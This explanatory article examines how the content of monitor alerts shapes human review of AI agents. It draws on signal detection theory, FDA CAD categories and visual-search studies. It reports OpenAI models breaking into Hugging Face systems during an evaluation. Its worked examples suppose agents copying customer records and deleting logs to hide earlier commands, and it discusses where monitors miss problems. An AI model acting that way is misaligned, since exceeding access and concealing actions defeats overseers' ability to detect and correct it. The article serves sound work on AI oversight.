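# How the format of alerts affects human oversight of AI systems

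## What does a human overseer do when a monitor raises an alert?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Much of the recent concern is with AI agents, language models that write and run code, search files and send messages to carry out long tasks on their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The people who do this work are called overseers or reviewers. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they are typically either experts in the subject the system works on, who can judge whether its output is right, or oversight specialists trained in how AI systems fail.

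No reviewer can read everything that thousands of agents do, so organisations use software monitors. A monitor examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and raises an alert, or flag, when something may need attention. The alert may be all that a reviewer sees of a session before deciding whether to look further. Designers choose what an alert contains. Some alerts only point to a place worth checking, while others name the kind of problem the monitor has found.

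### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors are rules. A rule might block any command that deletes files outside a project folder, or hold an email until the user approves it. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they usually apply to one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking single actions is too narrow for agents that work for hours or days, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

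A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new cases, for instance by how likely a message is to ask for help with a crime. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alert.

Language models can also serve as monitors. They read the transcript of a session, which may include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can explain in prose why it looks suspicious. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running agents follows the whole session in this way.

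A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers an AI model computes while producing its output. It gives a score without an explanation, so someone has to decide what the score means before a reviewer can use it.

### From alert to intervention

OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the transcripts of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. Suppose that, in a system like this, an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the agent also copies a file of customer records into an unrelated folder. The alert would join a queue. A reviewer would open it, read the steps around the copying, and look for an innocent explanation, such as the test needing those records. The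 reviewer would then close the alert, question the engineer, withdraw the agent's access, or pass the case to someone with more authority.

A monitor can also intervene before a human reviews what happened. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

A third arrangement sets a deadline. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then connected its monitors to automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reviewer who is still unsure at the deadline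 is therefore expected to stop the agent, which would keep running if the alert were unresolved in an ordinary queue.

The right people can receive an alert in time and still let the AI system continue. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could go on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

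### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for identifying where oversight can fail. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again because the intervention has changed the system. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening.

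For that to work, three conditions have to hold on the monitoring side and two on the intervening side:

- Information availability. The relevant cues have to be within the reviewer's reach, and in time. Cues that are hidden, late or scattered over several systems are of little use.
- Information detection. The reviewer has to notice the cues, which a crowded screen, poor training or flagging attention can prevent.
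- Information interpretation. The reviewer has to judge correctly how likely and how serious the problem is.
- Oversight capability. The reviewer needs the authority, the skill and the willingness to act, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job.
- Intervention feasibility. There has to be an action available that would deal with the risk at a tolerable cost in time, effort and disruption.

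An alert mostly affects the first three. It supplies a cue and draws attention to it, and if it identifies the problem, it also begins the interpretation. It cannot give a reviewer permission to shut anything down. In the customer-records case, a reviewer may fully understand what the agent did but still have no power to stop it, which a better display would not change.

Gaube and colleagues also group the people who might receive an alert by their jobs. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs as they occur. Others work at what the framework calls the systemic layer, where developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. For example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is acting in real time, but if she notices that the tool keeps making the same mistake, she can tell the developers. The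 framework is conceptual. The researchers tried its accompanying template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether overseers who used it caught more errors.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint stimuli against a noisy background. It applies to any task in which a person or device has to report whether a problem is present. Reporting a real problem is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a problem when there is none is a false alarm, and correctly staying silent about a harmless case is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real problems that are reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are reported as problems.

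Imagine that every session receives a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of harmless sessions form one bell curve and those of harmful sessions form another, further to the right, and the two overlap. A cutoff somewhere along the scale decides which sessions get reported. Performance then depends on two separate things: how far apart the curves lie, which is discrimination or d′, and where the cutoff sits, which is the criterion or c. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, use the standard formulas:

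d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reports carry no information. A c of zero means no bias toward or against reporting, and a higher c means the person or monitor requires more evidence before reporting.

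The two measures should be kept apart because a reviewer can catch more problems without getting any better at recognising them. For example, a new display might raise the share of harmful sessions a reviewer reports from 70% to 84%, and the share of harmless ones from 10% to 21%. The reviewer's d′ is about 1.8 in both cases, but the criterion falls from 0.38 to −0.09, which means the reviewer has become readier to report. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms.

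### Why most alerts can be false

Even when a monitor is good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose 50 of 10,000 agent sessions are harmful, which makes the base rate (the share of all cases that are real problems) 0.5%. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
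| Alert | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,552 | 9,557 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of 443 alerts, 45 point to a real problem. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is about 10%.

The monitor in the table has a d′ of about 3.0, higher than the 2.6 of an aid that Wiczorek and Meyer gave some of the students in their experiment. The aid's alarms were right more often, 90% of the time, because the base rate was higher, with half of the products in the simulated factory inspection being faulty. If half of the 10,000 agent sessions were harmful, the monitor would raise 4,500 true alerts and 200 false ones, and 96% of its alerts would be right.

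An alert that is right one time in ten still raises the probability that a session is harmful about twentyfold, from 0.5% to 10%. A reviewer therefore has strong reason to read the session but little reason to shut it down before reading it, since stopping every flagged session would interrupt 398 harmless ones.

Designers could set a stricter threshold. If the same monitor flagged only 0.4% of harmless sessions, its hit rate would fall to about 65%, assuming the two bell curves had equal width. The queue would shrink from 443 alerts to about 72, of which 32 would be right, but the monitor would miss 18 harmful sessions instead of 5. In safety-related work, designers tend to set thresholds very low instead, accepting the false alarms in order to miss as few critical events as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach.

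Real base rates for AI agents may well be lower than in the example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, by OpenAI's own count, tens of millions of sessions over five months of internal use produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. The count leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so it cannot establish the base rate. But if one session in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor in the table would raise more than 400 false alerts for every true one.

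The reviewer acts as a second detector, checking only the sessions that the monitor flags. If reviewers confirm 80% of the 45 true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of the 398 false ones, they intervene in 36 harmful sessions and about 20 harmless ones. Fourteen harmful sessions continue, nine because a reviewer dismissed the alert and five because the monitor never raised one. Better alerts might help reviewers catch some of the nine, but changing the format can't help with the five that produced no alert.

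### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm: compliance, which is acting because an alert appeared, and reliance, which is not acting because none did. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both by how far a person's criterion shifts. Suppose a reviewer working without the monitor has a criterion of 0.4. If it drops to −0.3 when an alert is showing, compliance is 0.7. If it rises to 1.0 when there is no alert, reliance is 0.6. A reviewer who ignored the monitor would score zero on both.

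Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, conclude from a review of research on automated aids that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. After many false alarms, people learn that an alert means little, and they spend time verifying it before they respond. After a miss, they learn that something can be wrong even when there is no alert, and they go back to checking for themselves. False alarms can also affect reliance. Drnec and colleagues cite work in which people spent too much time watching the automation when the positive predictive value was below 75%. None of this research tested people overseeing AI agents.

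If the pattern does carry over, the table above suggests that the reviewer would see many more of the monitor's false alerts than its misses. Working through the queue means opening 398 false alerts, and that many can cause alert fatigue, a weaker response to later alerts. A miss comes to light only if somebody inspects unflagged sessions, where about one in 1,900 is harmful. The false alerts would therefore put pressure on compliance every day, while reliance could stay high because the reviewer never sees the misses.

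When a monitor distinguishes real problems from harmless behaviour better than the reviewer does, following it more closely would often improve the result, but Wiczorek and Meyer note that people in most studies follow such aids too little. Automation bias is the opposite error, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias might stop a session because of an alert even though the transcript plainly explains the behaviour, or overlook something suspicious on the screen because the monitor did not flag it. Drnec and colleagues link the bias to a preference for the least mental effort and report that it grows under heavy workload.

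The over-reliance effect is the rise in a reviewer's errors on cases where the monitor is wrong or raises no alert, compared with the same kind of cases reviewed without a monitor. If reviewers alone miss 20% of a set of harmful sessions, and miss 35% of them when a monitor is running and has failed to flag them, the effect is 15 percentage points. An average over all cases can hide this effect completely, because the monitor may help reviewers on the many sessions it gets right while making them worse on the few where they are the only remaining check.

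## How does an alert that says where to look differ from one that says what is there?

Two alerts about the same event can contain very different amounts of information. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a test server keeps failing. The disk is full, and at step 41 of a long session the agent deletes a folder of log files, the records that programs keep of what they have done. Clearing space may simply be part of the job. But those logs also recorded the agent's own earlier commands, so deleting them could hide something it did at step 23. A monitor flags the session, and the alert could convey any of five things:

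| What the alert conveys | Example | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| That something is unusual | "Unusual session" | Which part matters, what happened there, whether it was harmful, what to do |
| Where it is | "Review step 41" | What the agent did at that step, whether it was harmful, what to do |
| What kind of thing it is | "Possible log tampering" | Whether the label fits, how much harm was done, what to do |
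| How likely it is | "Log tampering: 70%" | Whether to believe the figure in this case, and whether 70% is enough to act on |
| What to do | "Pause the agent" | Whether to comply |

"Unusual session" and "Review step 41" are attention alerts, "Possible log tampering" is a classification alert, and "Pause the agent" is an action recommendation. Any of these can include a likelihood.

An alert can convey the content in one row of the table without conveying the content in the rows above it. For example, "Possible log tampering" doesn't give the step, so the reviewer may have to search the whole session for it. "Pause the agent" gives neither a place nor a reason, so a reviewer who wants to check it has to work out what the monitor could have found. Designers can also combine several kinds of content in one message, such as "Step 41: possible log tampering, 70%. Pause the agent."

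Labels also differ in how much interpretation they contain. "Log files deleted" describes an event that anyone can confirm by reading the command. "Log tampering" adds that the deletion was meant to conceal something, which the command alone cannot show. Both are classifications, but the more interpretation a label contains, the more of the reviewer's work the monitor has already done, correctly or not. Radiologists make a similar distinction between calling something a mass and calling it a cancer.

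### The stages of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of how much of a task a machine has taken over. It has four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) matches these to sensing, perceiving, deciding and responding in people. Each stage has its own level of automation, from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it does everything without consulting anyone.

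Arakawa and Yakura (2022), in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication*, explain the scale with the cockpit warning "Pull up!", which sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The warning is at level 4 for decision and action selection because it suggests one action and leaves the pilot to carry it out. A system that takes the controls if the pilot doesn't respond is at level 7. In the log case, "Pause the agent" is equivalent to "Pull up!", while a monitor that itself pauses the session is performing action implementation.

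The alert "Review step 41" is harder to classify. It brings a step into view, which resembles information acquisition, but picking out that step requires analysis because the software must first compare it with normal behaviour.

Arakawa and Yakura's own tool, REsCUE, also automates part of the work and leaves the rest to a person. They built it for executive coaches, who meet clients one to one and try to read their posture and gestures as well as their words. REsCUE fits a statistical model to the client's behaviour, marks the moments that are least probable under the model, and displays them next to typical moments for comparison. The coach has to work out what the change means. Arakawa and Yakura rate the tool's automation at level 10 for both acquisition and analysis, and at level 1 for the other two stages.

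A tool that labelled the same moment "defensive" would also count as information analysis, although it would supply the interpretation that REsCUE leaves to the coach. So the model does not cleanly separate attention alerts from classification alerts, though it does separate both from action recommendations. The separation from action recommendations matters because, as *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* points out, decision automation typically has a person choose whether to comply, which is dangerous if the person trusts a faulty decision.

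The model is safer to use for its terms than for predicting behaviour. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Detection, diagnosis and triage in US regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence to ask for when a company wants to sell software that reads scans. It classifies the software partly by the information it gives the clinician, and one of its distinctions is almost exactly that between software that shows where to look and software that identifies what is there.

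In guidance issued in 2022, the FDA defines computer-assisted detection (CADe) devices as systems meant to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) devices provide further information, such as how likely a disease is, or its type, severity, stage or recommended intervention. In the guidance's example, an algorithm that marks lung nodules on a CT scan counts as CADx if it also gives each nodule a probability of being malignant.

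Computer-aided triage and notification (CADt) software brings urgent scans to a clinician's attention sooner. The FDA (2020) order that created the category specifies that the software notifies chosen clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready, but does not mark or highlight any location in it. The entry for CADt in FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the device gives no other information from its analysis of the image. CADt software leaves every case in the queue, but its name is easy to misread because the 2022 guidance also uses "computer-triage" for software that declares some patients normal so that no clinician needs to read their scans.

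In the log case, a CADt-style alert would move the session to the top of the queue, and a CADe-style alert would highlight step 41. "Possible log tampering", "70%" and "Pause the agent" would all be CADx. The FDA's CADx category therefore combines content that the stages-of-automation model divides between analysis and decision. Even with CADx, the clinician remains responsible for the outcome. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a federal regulation covering one group of CADx products, leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinical user.

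Some software both marks where to look and identifies what is there, and the FDA has a separate category for it, CADe/x. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) reported in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* that people often confused detection with diagnosis because "CAD" stood for both, and that the most popular system of the time combined them. A study described only as a test of "CAD" may therefore leave unclear what its readers saw on the screen.

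### Missing something versus reading it differently

A reviewer and a monitor can disagree because one missed something the other found, or because they interpreted the same thing differently. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call these attention and comprehension differences, and build a mathematical model of how each affects a person who receives advice from an AI system. Their main example is medical diagnosis, but the model can be applied to the log case.

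Suppose that a session can contain two signs of trouble: a deletion of logs and a connection to an unfamiliar server. In the model, one of the signs is critical, meaning that it is present exactly when the session is harmful. The other is noise. Nobody knows for certain which is which. If Z is 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one, and ε is random noise that is also 1 or 0, then

X(critical sign) = Z

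X(other sign) = ε

where X is 1 if the sign is present.

The reviewer's attention skill, π, is the probability of noticing a sign that is present. The reviewer's comprehension skill, p, is the probability of correctly picking the critical sign. The monitor has its own values of π and p. In the basic version, neither ever reports a sign that isn't there. Under the model's assumptions, each judges a session harmful only after finding the sign it treats as critical.

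Suppose the reviewer believes the deletion is the critical sign. She finds no deletion and clears the session, but the monitor classifies it as harmful. If the monitor found a deletion, the two have an attention difference. She overlooked something she considers decisive, so she changes her mind, however skilled she is. If the monitor found no deletion either and relied on the server connection, they have a comprehension difference. She then changes her mind only if her comprehension skill is below a threshold that rises with the monitor's comprehension skill.

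Hiding the evidence can therefore make the monitor more persuasive. In one set of values that Li and colleagues use, 24.7% of cases are positive and the noise is present 23% of the time. The person notices 81.9% of the signs that are present. The AI system notices 91.6% of them and picks the critical sign 77.5% of the time. With these values, a reviewer with a comprehension skill of 82% might notice the server connection but no deletion. If the alert shows her that the monitor found no deletion either, the probability that the session is harmful is about 46%, and she lets her decision stand.

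If she sees only the verdict "harmful", she has to allow for the possibility that the monitor found a deletion she missed. That possibility has a probability of about 15%, and if it is true, both signs are present and the session must be harmful. Her estimate is a weighted average of the two explanations:

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.46 ≈ 0.54

This is above one half, the cutoff in the model, so she follows the monitor. Hiding the evidence has a stronger effect on a less attentive reviewer, because she has even more reason to suspect that she missed something.

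Evidence can persuade a reviewer without making her right, but in the model, a reviewer who cares only about accuracy never does worse, on average, for seeing it. Seeing the evidence can help her even when she and the monitor agree. Suppose the monitor detected the deletion at step 41 but raised no alert because it treated the server connection as critical and found no connection. If the reviewer missed the deletion, both would clear the session. She might have reversed her decision if the deletion had been on her screen. However, Li and colleagues find that hiding the evidence can improve decisions in some situations, for instance when people reject good advice because following it would make them look less competent.

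The alert "Review step 41" can settle a difference in attention, because the reviewer can open the step and see what she overlooked. But she may look at the deletion there and still consider it innocent, so the alert cannot settle a difference in comprehension. "Possible log tampering" with no step attached is close to the bare verdict in the model, because she cannot tell whether the monitor found something new or gave more weight to something she had already dismissed. Adding the step would let her check which of these happened.

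The result depends on the kind of mistakes a monitor makes. Li and colleagues show that attention differences remain more persuasive if both sides occasionally report signs that aren't there. But if false reports of signs are possible and misses are not, comprehension differences become more persuasive. A false report here would be an alert about a deletion that never took place, whereas most of the false alerts counted earlier could point to real events with innocent explanations. A rule that matches delete commands should seldom report a deletion that didn't happen, but a language model summarising a long session could.

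The model is theoretical and assumes a person who applies the laws of probability perfectly. Li and colleagues think it may explain why radiologists in a study by Lebovitz and colleagues relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, which depends more on interpreting what is visible.

### Hard cases

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied eight readers at two British breast-screening centres who used a commercial detection system. The system put an asterisk on a possible mass, a triangle on possible microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium), and a four-pointed star where it found both. Marks were larger where the algorithm gave a higher likelihood of cancer. Each mark therefore showed the reader where to look, what kind of finding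 the system had detected and the estimated likelihood of cancer.

These marks are classification alerts, not attention alerts, even though they contain no words. They classify what is visible in the image without indicating whether it is cancer. If readers given such marks find more cancers than readers without them, the marked locations may not be the only reason.

**An unlabelled alert from the "fraud detector".** Suppose a bank's staff all know one of their monitors as the fraud detector, and its alerts contain only a transaction number. These are formally attention alerts, but the staff know the monitor looks only for fraud, so they read each one as possible fraud. Adding those words to the message would change little for them, though a new employee who hadn't heard the nickname would learn much less from the number alone. Similarly, in radiology, FDA guidance allows a CADe device to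 look for a single type of abnormality, such as polyps in the colon, so a clinician who knows which product is running knows what each mark is supposed to be. The FDA still classes this as detection, but for the clinician it is closer to a classification alert.

The FDA asks makers of CADe software to describe the shape, size, border and colour of their marks, any of which could carry a meaning. If a monitor shows some alerts in red and others in yellow, reviewers will probably take red to mean more serious, even if the designer didn't intend that. A red "Review step 41" then includes a severity rating, which would fall under CADx in the FDA's definitions. If every alert is red, the colour doesn't distinguish one case from another, although a new reviewer might still take each alert for an emergency.

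Even the simplest alert applies a threshold that sorts sessions into those the monitor flags and those it doesn't, so in that sense every alert classifies. CADt software does this explicitly by separating urgent scans from the rest.

An alert that says what is there can name the wrong problem, even when it points to the right place. If an agent deletes logs at step 41, "Review step 41" is a reasonable alert as long as the step deserved a look, even if the deletion turns out to be harmless. "Possible log tampering" also makes a claim about what happened. If the agent deleted the logs by mistake and destroyed records that the company needed, the monitor has found a real problem but misidentified it as tampering. An organisation that counts only whether each alert led to a real problem would then record both alerts as hits.

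The hard cases suggest that wording alone is not enough to classify an alert. Its meaning also depends on the symbols and colours around it and on what the reviewer knows about the monitor. The same alert can effectively have different formats for two reviewers if only one of them knows how the monitor works.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A classifier can score a case only against the categories in its training examples. Often the scores have to add up to 100%, so the classifier divides the full 100% among those categories even when the case is unlike anything in the training data.

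Suppose a monitor's list of categories includes "data theft", "log tampering" and "destructive command", but nothing that describes two agents handing the same task back and forth and running up a large computing bill. If this happens, the monitor may raise no alert because no category scores high enough. Or it may apply the nearest category, perhaps "data theft" because of all the messages, and a reviewer who finds no stolen data may close the alert. Adding an "other" category would help, but that label doesn't describe what is wrong, so the result would still be an attention alert.

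An alert chosen from a fixed list can only name problems that someone anticipated. A language model can avoid this limit by writing its alerts in free text, but not if the alert form makes it choose from a menu.

Anomaly detection, the method behind REsCUE, needs no list because it compares behaviour with what is usual. It could flag the two agents simply because they normally exchange a few messages and tonight they have exchanged thousands. But it can only detect what is unusual in the things it measures, and a fault that has been there from the start will look normal. It also flags harmless oddities. Arakawa and Yakura describe REsCUE marking the moment when a client took a personal organiser out of a briefcase. Most such moments meant nothing, though experienced coaches occasionally learned something by asking themselves why the client had done that at that moment.

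The first version of the tool relied on fixed categories, using existing software to recognise emotions and pick out important remarks. Expert coaches started to ignore its output once it contradicted what they saw. They objected that the categories were too simple to reflect small changes in a client's behaviour. Crossed arms, for example, may mean that a client is defensive or that they are persisting with a difficult question. The coaches were good at interpreting gestures but worried about missing them while running the session, so a tool that only pointed things out gave them the help they needed.

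This account comes from the tool's developers, and the coaches who used the tool were interpreting conversations while taking part in them. Arakawa and Yakura recommend leaving interpretation to people when they are experts, but an overseer of AI agents may not be an expert on every case in the queue. A reviewer who has never worked with the test server could open step 41, see an ordinary delete command, and not know what the logs contained.

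## What happens to a reviewer's search when an alert only directs attention?

An alert such as "Review step 41" draws a reviewer to step 41, but it can also change how carefully she reads everything else. The evidence comes mostly from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and report whether it is there. Radiologists do this with scans, and security staff do it with X-rays of luggage. None of the people in these studies were overseeing AI agents. Reviewing an agent's transcript is a similar task, but the findings may not carry over, because a reviewer reads the transcript step by step and can't take in the whole session at a glance.

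### How a mark attracts attention

An object that differs sharply from its surroundings tends to attract attention even if it has nothing to do with the task. Psychologists call this attention capture. *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search* (Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment by Theeuwes in which people took longer to find a green circle if one of the other shapes was red. Researchers still disagree about whether capture is automatic or whether people can control it.

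An irrelevant object that captures attention slows a search, but a mark in the right place should speed it up. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured the effect of marks that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They asked 163 people, most recruited online, to look for a T among Ls. Each image had 12 letters, rotated at random and partly hidden by visual noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T.

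One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one of the letters in every image with a T and in half of the images without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Both of these groups knew that the circles would sometimes miss the T, but not how often.

| | No circles | Circle on 25% of targets | Circle on 75% of targets |
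|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Share found when the circle was on the target | n/a | 84% | 89% |
| Share found when the circle was on another letter | n/a | 62% | 42% |
| Average time to find a target with a circle on it | 3.3 s (no circle) | 2.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Average time to answer "absent" correctly with a circle showing | 4.4 s (no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

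With the more accurate circles, people found a circled T in less than half the time the group without circles needed. They were also better at telling images with a T from images without one, with a d′ of 2.87 against 2.12.

### When the search ends too early

A reviewer who has found nothing has to decide when to stop looking. The point at which she stops is her quitting threshold, and early quitting means stopping sooner than she otherwise would have.

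The more accurate circles seem to have made people stop searching early. When the circle was on the wrong letter, the group with these circles found only 42% of the targets, compared with 63% in the group without circles. This over-reliance effect of 21 percentage points isn't visible in the group's overall score of 78%. The group also answered "absent" about a second faster than the other groups, even when no circle was showing. A circle shortened the search by another quarter of a second.

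Some of this was reasonable. Each person saw 300 images, about 100 of them with a T. In the group with accurate circles, about 75 circles were on a T, 25 were on an L in an image that had a T elsewhere, and 100 were in images with no T. So when the circled letter was an L, there was a T elsewhere in 25 of 125 images, or 20%. In the group with inaccurate circles, the figure was 75 of 175, or 43%, which gave people more reason to keep looking. But a 20% chance is worth a second of searching if the target matters, and Moher and colleagues point out that a fuller search would have required little from participants except time.

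An earlier eye-tracking study, *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), found signs of the same problem. It tested 47 people without relevant training on a search task in which red circles marked possible targets. When a circle marked the wrong item, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere, and they looked at less of the image when circles were present. They didn't answer noticeably faster, but the times are harder to interpret because some images had several circles.

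A conspicuous object can shorten a search even if people avoid looking at it. Shaikh and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 people searching for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. Half of the displays included a large, red, tilted line that was never the target. People missed 6.5% of the targets when the red line was there and 4.2% when it wasn't. When there was no target, they looked at the red line in 16% of displays, compared with 46% for an ordinary tilted line. They still covered less of the display before giving up than they did when the red line was absent.

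In *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) doubt that the threshold changes. They suggest that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer "present" or "absent", and that a conspicuous non-target provides a sudden burst of evidence for "absent". When they made the red line vertical, like the target, people took longer to answer "absent", and in one of two experiments they missed fewer targets. A mark on a suspicious-looking step might therefore prolong a reviewer's search, while a mark on an obviously innocent step might shorten it. The comparison is loose, though, because the red lines were objects in the display, not marks that software had added.

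In the experiments reported in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, asking people to put accuracy before speed reduced early quitting but did not eliminate it.

### Why people miss rare problems more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One reason is that they learn to expect nothing and stop before they have searched the whole display. Another is that a low base rate makes any suspicious sign less likely to be a real target, just as it makes most alerts false. A reviewer who takes this into account will require stronger evidence before reporting a target, and so will miss more of them.

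*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a hospital test of whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, researchers inserted 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The second reading also took place under laboratory conditions, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two.

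Marks can make a viewer more likely to miss the targets that the software overlooks. Suppose a system marks three out of four targets. If half of all images contain a target, one image in eight will contain an unmarked one. If only a tenth of images contain a target, that falls to one in 40, and the viewer may come to assume that an image without a mark has no target.

*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) used eye tracking and an artificial task modelled on breast screening to compare searches for common and rare targets. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students searched for a T in 384 images, in blocks where 50% or 10% of the images contained one. They were more likely to miss a target if the software had not marked it, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. The researchers suggested that people who expect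 the software to mark most targets start to demand more evidence for anything unmarked.

In a second experiment, with 31 new participants, the software gave its result for a region only after the participant had selected it. The software then did not make participants worse at finding unmarked targets, and it helped slightly when targets were rare. Drew and colleagues compared each display only with no marks, not with the other display, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out, so it is too early to conclude that this display is better. Whether reviewers should see marks only after a first reading is a separate question.

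### Highlights that adapt to the overseer

If highlights distract people from everything else, an interface could show a highlight only when the overseer is unlikely to notice the problem unaided. Klößner, Belo and colleagues are trying to build such an interface for a person supervising four delivery drones (*Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, 2026). The dashboard displays eight readings for each drone, including its battery level and whether its rotors work.

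They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and learns which of them earn the highest score. At each moment, the score is

R = −Σ w × |actual reading − what the user believes it is| − H × number of highlights

The sum covers all 32 readings. The weight w reflects how important a reading is, and is 100 for a rotor but 1 for the distance to a drone's destination. H is the penalty for a highlight, which Klößner and colleagues set at 500. If a rotor's value changes from 1 (working) to 0 (failed) and the user hasn't noticed, the score falls by 100 at every time step. Showing a highlight for one step lowers the score as much as five steps of the user not knowing about the rotor, so it is worthwhile only if it would prevent a larger loss.

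The user is also simulated. A model trained on gaze data from earlier work predicts which icon a person is likely to look at next, and it is more likely to pick highlighted icons. Once the simulated user looks at an icon, the user's belief about that icon's reading becomes correct.

In one example, a drone was in dangerously high wind while its failed rotor was starting to work again. The software highlighted the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind reading and then the rotor, and the software removed the highlight. It never highlighted the wind, because the user already knew about it. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily.

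Klößner and colleagues have tested the highlighting only with a simulated user, though they plan to test it with real users. Their results are preliminary and qualitative, and the software sometimes failed to highlight things when a highlight would probably have helped. The software responds to what the simulated user currently believes but relies on a general model of where people look, so it is not yet personalised in the usual sense.

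The simulation also leaves out an assumption that matters for real overseers, which is that a reading must be fine if it isn't highlighted. The simulated user learns only from the icons it looks at.

### Nineteen radiologists reading with marks

Marks can affect what experts report as well as where they look. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists from a screening programme in Tuscany read 120 mammograms that had originally been reported as negative. Within two years, 31 of the women had developed cancer and the other 89 had not.

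The radiologists first read the films without help. One to two weeks later they read them again with paper printouts on which software had marked places for a second look. The marks did not indicate whether a finding was cancer, but they were different for calcifications and for opacities, which are denser patches of tissue, so this was not a pure test of alerts that only direct attention.

Nineteen people each read 31 cancers and 89 other cases, which gave 589 cancer readings and 1,691 others. A hit here means recalling a woman with cancer for more tests, and a false alarm means recalling a woman without it. The last two rows show d′ and c, calculated from the pooled counts with the formulas given earlier.

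| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 589 | 190 (32%) | 248 (42%) |
| False alarms, of 1,691 | 287 (17%) | 405 (24%) |
| d′ | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| c | 0.71 | 0.45 |

With the marks, the radiologists found 58 more cancers but also made 118 more false recalls. The marks mostly made them more willing to recall patients, since their criterion for recall fell considerably while their discrimination, or ability to tell cancer from non-cancer, barely changed.

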